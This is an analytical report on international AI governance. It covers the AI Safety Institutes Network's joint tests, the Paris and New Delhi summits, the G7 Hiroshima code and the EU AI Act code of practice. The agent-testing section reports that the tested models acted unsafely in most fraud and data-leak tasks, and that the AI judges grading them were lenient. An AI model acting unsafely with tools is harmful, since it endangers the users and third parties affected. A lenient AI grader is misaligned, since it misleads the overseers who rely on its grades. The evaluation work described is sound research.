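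On SQuAD2.0, the American team's score was more than nine points above the British team's. The Americans had spent more time on their instructions and told the model to reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Both scores were valid, but the British team measured what the model did with little help, and the Americans came closer to measuring the best it could do.

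A difference of that size would be a serious problem for any common risk threshold. If governments had agreed on a limit of 80 points, Llama would have crossed it in Washington but not in London or Singapore. The ministers' plan at Seoul could not work until their institutes agreed on how to measure.

The American team also tested Llama in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Part of the gap may have arisen because the team gave the worked examples only in English.

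### The second joint test: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. It omits the United States, although the Network's own report credits the Americans with some input on the cyber results.

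Members translated prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore then ran these and English prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts tested whether the models would violate privacy, help with crime or infringe copyright, and whether they could be jailbroken. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

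The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi, for which AI models have less training data. A government that relied on the automatic grades might have wrongly concluded that the safeguards worked equally well in every language. The human reviews were also imperfect, since some languages had few reviewers and reviewers of the same language interpreted answers differently.

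For the cyber part, the UK tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on a French benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports over 130,000 cybersecurity prompts, which according to a footnote were 13,000 prompts run ten times each. Having learned from the first exercise, the members agreed on their prompting methods in advance. They all analysed the results in Inspect, which saved them from having to track down differences afterwards.

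### The third joint test: agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a browser or an email account. The members published the results in July 2025 for a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Nine of the ten members took part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among the participants and describes the exercise as the Network's largest to that date.

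Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The two models tested as agents behaved safely in about 40% of tasks in English, slightly more often than in other languages overall. The better model's highest rate in any language was about 57%, and the other's was about 35%. In the earlier exercise, where models only held conversations, the best results had reached about 99%. The models and topics were different, so the comparison is a rough indication at most, but it suggests that a model that responds safely in conversation can still act unsafely when it has tools.

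The models acting as judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages they were more lenient than people. Lenient judges make agents look safer than they are, which is a problem for institutes because they need automatic judges to get through thousands of tasks.

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cyber part on two other models. They changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. Letting the agents write twice as much text produced almost no extra successes. A setting that makes output more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. The testers also found that technical faults in the test environment had interfered with between 13% and 40% of the tasks the agents failed. Some of those failures may be due to the faults rather than a lack of skill, so testers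 who ignored the faults could underestimate how well a model can hack.

The Network named the models in its first two exercises but not in this one. Anonymity may have made developers more willing to take part, since some of the models were closed. Without the names, though, a company choosing an agent for its customers cannot tell which model scored 57% and which scored 35%.

### What the members agreed in San Diego

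The members turned this experience into eight principles, which they discussed in San Diego and published in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. In short, evaluators should:

1. Decide what an evaluation is for before they design it.
2. Explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance.
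4. Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. Report each evaluation separately.
6. Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
7. Give estimates of uncertainty and make test conditions realistic.
8. Consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these rules correspond to problems in the joint tests. Following the third would have explained the gap on SQuAD2.0, and the teams found the errors on GSM8K by following the fourth. The rules are sensible for measuring anything, but none covers what a government should do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

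The members did not settle whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to actual harm. They also left open what to test first when money and staff are short, how much to publish, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole system, with its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone.

By the Seoul meeting in July 2026, individual members had published answers to three of these questions. France's INESIA advised evaluators to ask first what decision a test will inform and what result would change it, and to start with light tests. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help people build weapons or defeat safeguards. Singapore's institute discussed how to create realistic tests of whole systems. The questions about risk models and templates remained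 open.

In Seoul, the Network also completed its first guidance document for independent evaluators. It covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable scoring, record-keeping and elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can). The next round of guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

### From testing methods to technical standards

The Network's guidance, which ten members issued for evaluators around the world, builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on benchmark tests. NIST says that the earlier San Diego principles also reflect much of the US centre's own work, including a draft on automated benchmarks.

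The members want to coordinate with standards bodies such as ISO, which could give the institutes more influence over companies. An institute has no legal power to force a developer to accept a test, but a customer or regulator can insist on a standard that contains the institute's method. Companies attend the Network's workshops and help write the standards, so they also help decide how others will test their models.

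### Whether the new name marked a retreat

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that the network dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government said the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In its explanation, the government discussed public trust, adoption, jobs and opportunities for business, but barely mentioned danger.

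The joint tests, all three of which took place under the old name, support part of that explanation. The first used school maths, and the reports on the second and third focused more on methods than on the safety of particular models. The Network had always worked mainly on improving measurement, and the new name describes that work more accurately.

But accuracy does not explain why the Network changed its name when it did. The British institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025, the American one did so in June, and the Network followed in December at a meeting in San Diego. The most likely reason is that the Trump administration disliked the word and the other members wanted to keep the United States involved. No member has said so, but the Americans were not listed as participants in the third test in summer 2025, and they then hosted the San Diego meeting and supplied much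 of the material for the principles.

There are also some signs of a change in substance. The members could not agree on whether evaluations should start from a theory of harm, a starting point safety testers would normally take for granted. UK AISI's accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings describe principles and guidance but no fourth joint test. But the members chose agents as their next subject, and agents caused the worst incidents of 2026.

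In December 2025, the network dropped the word "safety" from its name to keep the United States, the country with the most frontier developers, as a member. This was probably a good trade at the time, but it looked less good by November 2026, when the American centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings.

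## The Paris and New Delhi summits of 2025 and 2026

The Network of institutes stayed at ten members, but the summits that led to it kept growing. Participants from over 100 countries came to Paris in February 2025, and hundreds of thousands of people attended the New Delhi summit a year later. Far more countries endorsed the declarations than at Bletchley or Seoul, but the Paris text reduced frontier safety to a few phrases and the New Delhi text omitted it.

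### France changes the subject

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports more than 1,000 participants. Emmanuel Macron, France's president, wanted an optimistic event that would bring money into French AI, and announced over €109 billion of planned investment.

At Seoul, companies had promised safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but many missed the deadline. According to CSIS, none of the companies that met the deadline presented a framework at the event. They talked about innovation and launched products instead. Discussion of losing control over AI took place mostly at side events.

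### Fifty-eight countries, then 61

The French presidency issued two lists of signatories dated 11 February. The English list, in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 numbered entries, including the UN, the OECD, a consumer organisation and the company Hugging Face. Fifty-eight of the entries are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list has 57 different countries.

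The French version, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), corrects the mistake and adds Cambodia. It lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, and omits the other 13 organisations. The Canadian prime minister's website lists the same 60 names.

More countries joined after the summit closed. By 13 February the total was 61 countries plus the two regional bodies, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. These late additions explain most of the conflicting figures in the press, though some reports also counted the regional bodies as countries or added them twice.

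Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Nigeria, South Africa and South Korea signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Four other countries from Bletchley are missing from the list of 58: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Their absence attracted much less attention, and some may have been among the three late signatories.

### Two refusals for different reasons

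The British government said it agreed with much of the statement. It objected that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. A minister, Twycross (2025), gave Parliament the same explanation five months later and pointed out that the UK had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

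Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. He was right, but the government had complained about what the statement left out. The statement never mentions national security, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. Within days the government renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute, so its interest in security was probably genuine.

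Downing Street denied suspicions that the UK had followed the Americans in not signing the AI communique, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

The United States gave no official reason, but it apparently thought the statement went too far. CSIS reports that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateral work and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech also suggests this. He told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*), and went on to warn against excessive regulation. The British, by contrast, thought the statement too thin.

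### What the Paris statement kept and dropped

The signatories kept some of the language of the earlier summits. They wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other things, and wrote that its benefits depended on "advancing Trust and Safety". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. As at Bletchley, they also wanted to help developing countries build their own capacity.

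The Paris statement left out the word "frontier" and everything the Bletchley governments had written about catastrophic harm, cyberattacks, biotechnology and control. Its signatories did not ask developers to run any tests, and they did not mention the safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report published shortly before, or the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to discuss in Paris. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation.

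In place of these subjects came several that Bletchley had treated briefly or not at all:

- **Access and the public interest.** Nine countries founded a platform and incubator for public interest AI, to share data, computing power, training and funding. They were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.
- **Energy.** The summit was the first in the series to discuss how much power AI uses. The signatories welcomed an observatory on the subject at the International Energy Agency, whose director said it would open on 10 April.
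- **Labour.** They planned a network of observatories to study what AI does to jobs and working conditions.
- **Markets.** They wanted to avoid "market concentration", meaning control of AI by a few companies.

The energy observatory had an institution to run it and an opening date, unlike most of what governments agreed at Bletchley. But CSIS found few concrete actions overall, and some European officials were so disappointed that they considered asking for the summits to end. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

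Few of the leaders who attended can have influenced the wording. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the member states unanimously approved the Union's endorsement on 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

### New Delhi and the count of 91

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, expected at least 70 signatories to the summit's declaration, according to Perrigo (2026). On 21 February the Indian government announced 88 signatories, comprising 86 countries and two international organisations according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026).

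Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined the New Delhi Declaration, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Of the 91, 89 are countries.

The full text and list from the AI Impact Summit (2026), on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade, must date from between the two announcements. The list has 87 countries, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

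The United States, the United Kingdom and China joined the New Delhi declaration. Russia, Iran and Cuba also joined, though none of them had joined an earlier declaration in the series. Seven of the 58 countries that joined the Paris declaration, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, are not on the New Delhi list, nor is the African Union Commission.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
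|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 at launch | 58 on 11 February, 61 by 13 February | 86 on 21 February, 89 by 24 February |
| African countries | 3 | 7 of the 58 | 12 of the 87 on the embassy's list |
| United States and United Kingdom | Both joined | Neither joined | Both joined |
| China | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Severe risks from frontier models | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, failures of control | None named | None named |
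| Human rights | Mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned |

### A declaration that Washington could sign

The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, which the hosts called chakras: access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. It does not contain the words "safety", "frontier" or "risk".

Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest. In it, governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that allow innovation. They add that a better understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important, but don't specify those aspects. The only practical result is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice for anyone who wants to use it.

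Governments committed to very little elsewhere in the text either. They mostly "take note of" or "recognise" projects that others will run, and they use the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called at the summit for a global AI fund with a target of $3 billion, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), but the declaration includes no funding.

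The New Delhi text omits most of what the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris. It does not mention gender equality, linguistic diversity or the UN's work on AI, and it does not use the word "governance". Under the text, cooperation must respect "national sovereignty". The United States could therefore sign without changing its position. In his speech in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, rejected global governance of AI.

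The British signature is harder to explain. The New Delhi declaration offered less practical clarity on global governance than the Paris one and did not address national security at all. If those were the UK's reasons for refusing to sign in 2025, it should have refused again. Perhaps the government no longer expected much from these texts. It may also, despite its denial, have been unwilling to sign in Paris without the United States.

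As in Paris, the text was ready before the delegates arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that the EU's member states received on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

A group of companies made a separate pledge on 19 February, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group, a consultancy, names 11 signatories:

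- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **Canada:** Cohere.
- **India:** BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names the same companies except Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes a Chinese company. All seven foreign signatories had also signed at Seoul, where they promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not contain. The new pledge has no such rule, and neither of its parts concerns a dangerous capability, though Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as "a pair of safety commitments".

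In the first part, companies promise to develop better measures of how people use AI across the economy, and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit. A labour ministry could use these figures to work out which jobs are changing, and only the companies have them. But each company decides what to publish and has an interest in choosing figures that make its products look useful.

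The second part covers testing models in more languages and cultural settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first clear requirement of its kind, though a nonbinding one. Companies are to evaluate their models on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", but the excerpt the OECD reproduces doesn't specify who picks the subset. They are also to work with local organisations on tests for under-represented languages, so testing only in French and Spanish would not be enough.

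Testing in more languages could improve safety as well as usefulness. In its second joint test, the Network found that automatic grading of models' safeguards was least reliable in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. The pledge refers to multilingual "capabilities", so a company could probably satisfy it by checking only how well its model answers questions in Telugu, without testing whether the safeguards work in that language.

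Companies can report their progress through an existing OECD questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. It now has a checkbox for multilingual evaluation, with space for details and a note attributing the addition to the New Delhi pledge. The form also includes a question about how companies set thresholds for severe risks, a subject the summit declarations had dropped, and refers to the Seoul commitments.

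### Was frontier safety the price of a longer list?

Perrigo recalls that governments originally intended the summits for coordinating against threats from advanced AI. One interpretation is that the hosts later gave up that purpose to attract more signatories. The table is consistent with this, since the document with the fewest signatories describes severe risks in the most detail and the one with the most signatories does not describe them.

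But the earlier summits suggest that the trade was unnecessary. China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the United States all accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, and twenty-seven countries agreed on a more specific description of severe risks at Seoul. The Paris statement contained nothing about biological weapons or loss of control, and no government is known to have refused it because it gave such risks too much attention.

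The hosts' priorities and the change of government in Washington explain the loss better. Macron wanted investment, and India wanted wider use of AI, for which it secured promises of more than $250 billion. After January 2025 the American government was impatient with the whole subject of safety. Between Paris and New Delhi, the drafters removed mostly language on rights, diversity and governance, along with the little that remained on safety. That probably helped bring the United States back, so the first reading is partly right about the American signature, but it doesn't explain the other 88.

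China and the United States both endorsed a text on the dangers of frontier models at Bletchley, but at no later summit did both endorse another. The institutes' Network could not provide such an agreement between the two countries because China is not a member. Governments that still wanted a text on those dangers wrote it outside the summit series. Nine of them did so in the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which France launched in November 2026 and the United States did not join.

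### Whether other countries gained a say

The more favourable reading is that the later summits finally took up what matters to most countries, which have no frontier developers. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of summits that moved from existential risk to the real-world impact of AI. The governments of Senegal and Bangladesh, for example, can do little about how a Californian company trains its models, but they may care a good deal about the price of computing power, whether chatbots work in Wolof or Bengali, and what happens to call-centre jobs.

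There is good evidence that the agenda changed in these countries' favour. Four of the nine founders of the public interest platform were African or South American. In New Delhi, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere started a network for trustworthy AI, which plans safety research suited to developing countries. The language-testing pledge addresses a complaint that researchers outside rich countries had made for years.

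Having a subject on the agenda does not give a country a say in decisions, however. Countries that joined the New Delhi declaration after the summit accepted a finished text, and its voluntary platforms do not oblige anyone to give them chips or money. The companies kept control over which usage figures to release. Neither Nigeria, a founder of the Paris platform, nor South Africa is on the embassy's list for New Delhi, so Africa's gain in numbers came without two of its largest economies.

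Frontier risks also affect countries that do not build the models, though those who view the later summits favourably tend to assume otherwise. A cyberattack carried out with an American or Chinese model can hit a hospital in Nairobi, which may have fewer people to defend it. Countries without developers have no access to unreleased models and usually no testing institute of their own, so they depend more than others on the producing countries' promises. Twenty such countries were at least present at Bletchley when those promises were made. The later summits offered them more on access to AI and less on frontier safety, although they could have addressed both.

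### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The companies that signed in New Delhi should have published their usage figures by then.

Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, said in New Delhi that the 2027 Geneva summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few powers would not govern AI alone. The United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028, will be Switzerland's partner for the Geneva meeting.

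## The G7 code of conduct, the EU code of practice and technical standards

While the summits were moving away from frontier safety, the G7 and the European Union worked on how outsiders could tell whether companies were keeping their promises. The G7 wrote a code of conduct and later had the OECD design a public questionnaire about it. The EU has a code of practice that companies can use to show that they are complying with the AI Act.

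### The G7's eleven actions

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and started the Hiroshima AI Process, named after the city where the leaders met that May. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders endorsed a set of principles and a code based on them, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations that develop the most advanced systems. They should:

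1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish what their systems can do, where they fall short and what people should and should not use them for.
4. Share information and report incidents to other companies, governments and researchers.
5. Write, follow and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
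6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated material.
8. Give priority to research on risks to society, safety and security.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
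11. Take care over what data goes into a system, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Eight of the eleven points in the G7 code correspond to the eight White House commitments of three months earlier. The fifth, tenth and eleventh are new. The fifth is an early form of the safety frameworks that companies later promised at Seoul, but the G7 did not ask for risk thresholds, so a company could satisfy it with a fairly general policy.

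The G7 kept no list of companies that had signed the code, and until 2025 nobody could say with confidence who was following it. Governments could show support by joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan set up in 2024 for countries beyond the G7. In March 2026 the group had 66 member countries, and a parallel Partners' Community had 38 organisations, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Member countries support the process but do not commit to making their companies follow the code.

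### Who has reported to the OECD

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does much of the G7's technical work, launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. A company fills in a questionnaire built around the eleven actions. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the topics, including how the company identifies risks, secures its information and governs its work on AI. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the company's name and encourages annual updates.

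Thirteen developers agreed in advance to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). The list did not include Meta, xAI or any European or Chinese company.

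The first batch of published reports came from 19 organisations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) noted that some came from advisory firms and research and educational institutions. The number of frontier developers was therefore much smaller than 25.

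The reports make companies easier to compare because the companies all answer the same questions, but nobody checks the answers. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, and CADE notes that a listing is not a certificate. A company that described excellent procedures but did not follow them would probably face no consequences unless an employee or a journalist exposed the discrepancy.

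The OECD introduced version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which includes the questions on risk thresholds and multilingual testing, on 2 June 2026 (OECD, 2026). The OECD asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis.

### What the G7 added at Evian

France chaired the G7 in 2026, and the group's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026) lists Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland as guests. The ministers praised the revised questionnaire, welcomed more developing countries into the Friends Group, and planned talks that would include the OECD and members of the Network of institutes (G7, 2026). These talks could eventually connect what companies report with what government testers find, although the ministers did not ask the institutes to check the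 reports.

G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI, including in the financial sector. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practice "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models". Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement, which does not mention the Hiroshima code and contains no requests to developers.

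Most of the leaders' discussion of frontier AI was about access. On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and Anthropic had shut them down worldwide without notice (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026). Five days later the leaders met the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other AI companies. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

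The G7 leaders did not agree at Evian on common tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Bitter also writes that they unanimously agreed to "common standards" for assessing AI models, but the phrase comes from their call on protecting children online and refers to standards for judging how AI affects "minors' safety". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for something closer to common tests in a lunch speech to the leaders. He wanted an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing", according to Newsday (2026).

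### The three chapters of the EU code

The EU's AI Act places duties on any provider that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act describes these duties in broad terms. Thirteen independent experts drew up a code of practice that turns them into specific measures, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form on which providers document their models. The copyright chapter covers the policy each provider must have for complying with copyright law. Both apply to all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk" under the AI Act.

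The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The safety chapter contains ten commitments. Signatories must always examine four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents.

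### Who signed, who signed one chapter and who refused

The earlier of two versions of the European Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 28 companies and organisations that signed the whole code, and the later one lists 21. Neither version is dated. The later list omits eight of the earlier names, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and adds one, AI Studio Delta. The eight are little known, and some may not provide general-purpose models at all.

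| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code (later list) and the Seoul pledge | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed the whole code (later list) but not the Seoul pledge | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
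| Publicly refused | Meta |

Of the 20 companies in the Seoul pledge, eight signed the whole EU code, xAI signed part of it, and the other eleven signed none of it. No Chinese developer signed. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax had all joined the Seoul pledge but did not sign the code, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign it either.

xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025. It said it "supports AI safety", as The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported, but it objected to other parts of the code as harmful to innovation and thought the copyright chapter went too far. It must still obey the law on transparency and copyright, and has to show that it does so in some other way.

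Meta had refused to sign two weeks earlier. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. The complaint about going beyond the Act has some force, since a code that expands a sentence of law into a page of measures will contain details that legislators never voted on. But refusing to sign exposed Meta to more uncertainty, because a company outside the code has to persuade the regulator that its own methods are good enough. It also left Meta free to argue that the Act requires less than the code does.

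The US government sided with the companies and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Signing was voluntary, and Meta refused, but the law puts companies that refuse at a disadvantage.

### What a signature changes in law

Companies have the same duties whether or not they sign the EU code of practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how signatories and non-signatories prove in different ways that they are complying.

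When it oversees a signatory, the AI Office mainly checks whether the company is following the code. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must report its own measures and explain why they are adequate. The Commission suggests doing this with a "gap analysis" that compares the measures with the code's recommendations, so the code is in effect the standard for non-signatories too. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

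Signing the code may also reduce a fine, because the Commission may take a company's work under the code into account when it sets the amount. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office can still find that a signatory of the code of practice has broken the AI Act, and other EU laws also apply. In January 2026, the Commission opened a Digital Services Act investigation into X over sexual images made with xAI's Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

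### When the AI Office can act

Since adopting the AI Act, the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties, including with fines |
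| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply too |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for most high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. It prefers to start with what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues", and keeps its formal powers for cases the dialogues do not settle.

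The AI Office quickly used one of those powers. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models.

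Staffing may limit how much the EU AI Office can do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people days before its enforcement powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a think tank, for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Thirty-six people can read safety frameworks and question companies about them, but testing every major release in depth would be much harder, so the office will presumably depend heavily on what companies tell it.

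### The 10^25 threshold, with an example

The safety duties apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose.

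For many language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each parameter and each token, the model needs about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, which is where the six comes from.

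Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that three institutes used in their first joint test, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The model's weights are openly available, but the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. Because the model was released in July 2024, Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

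A provider has to make this calculation before it starts the main training run. If it expects to pass the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The AI Office can therefore learn about a powerful model months before its release, which none of the voluntary agreements guarantees.

### Capable models below the threshold

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how the measure can fail. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and the compute estimate should count only those. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, it beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the training compute.

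More efficient designs like this one make any fixed number less reliable over time. The Commission's counting rules leave other gaps:

- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. The compute that went into the large model does not count towards the small one's total, even if the same company made both. If the large model writes private training text for the small one, the compute for writing that text does count.
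- **Research.** Failed experiments and exploratory projects do not count, although what the staff learn from them may make the final model much better.
- **Thinking time.** Many models now do better on hard problems if they work on them for longer. That happens after training, so it does not count either.
- **Estimation error.** A provider's estimate may be wrong by up to 30%. A company that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 could have a model whose true figure is 1.17 × 10^25, above the threshold.

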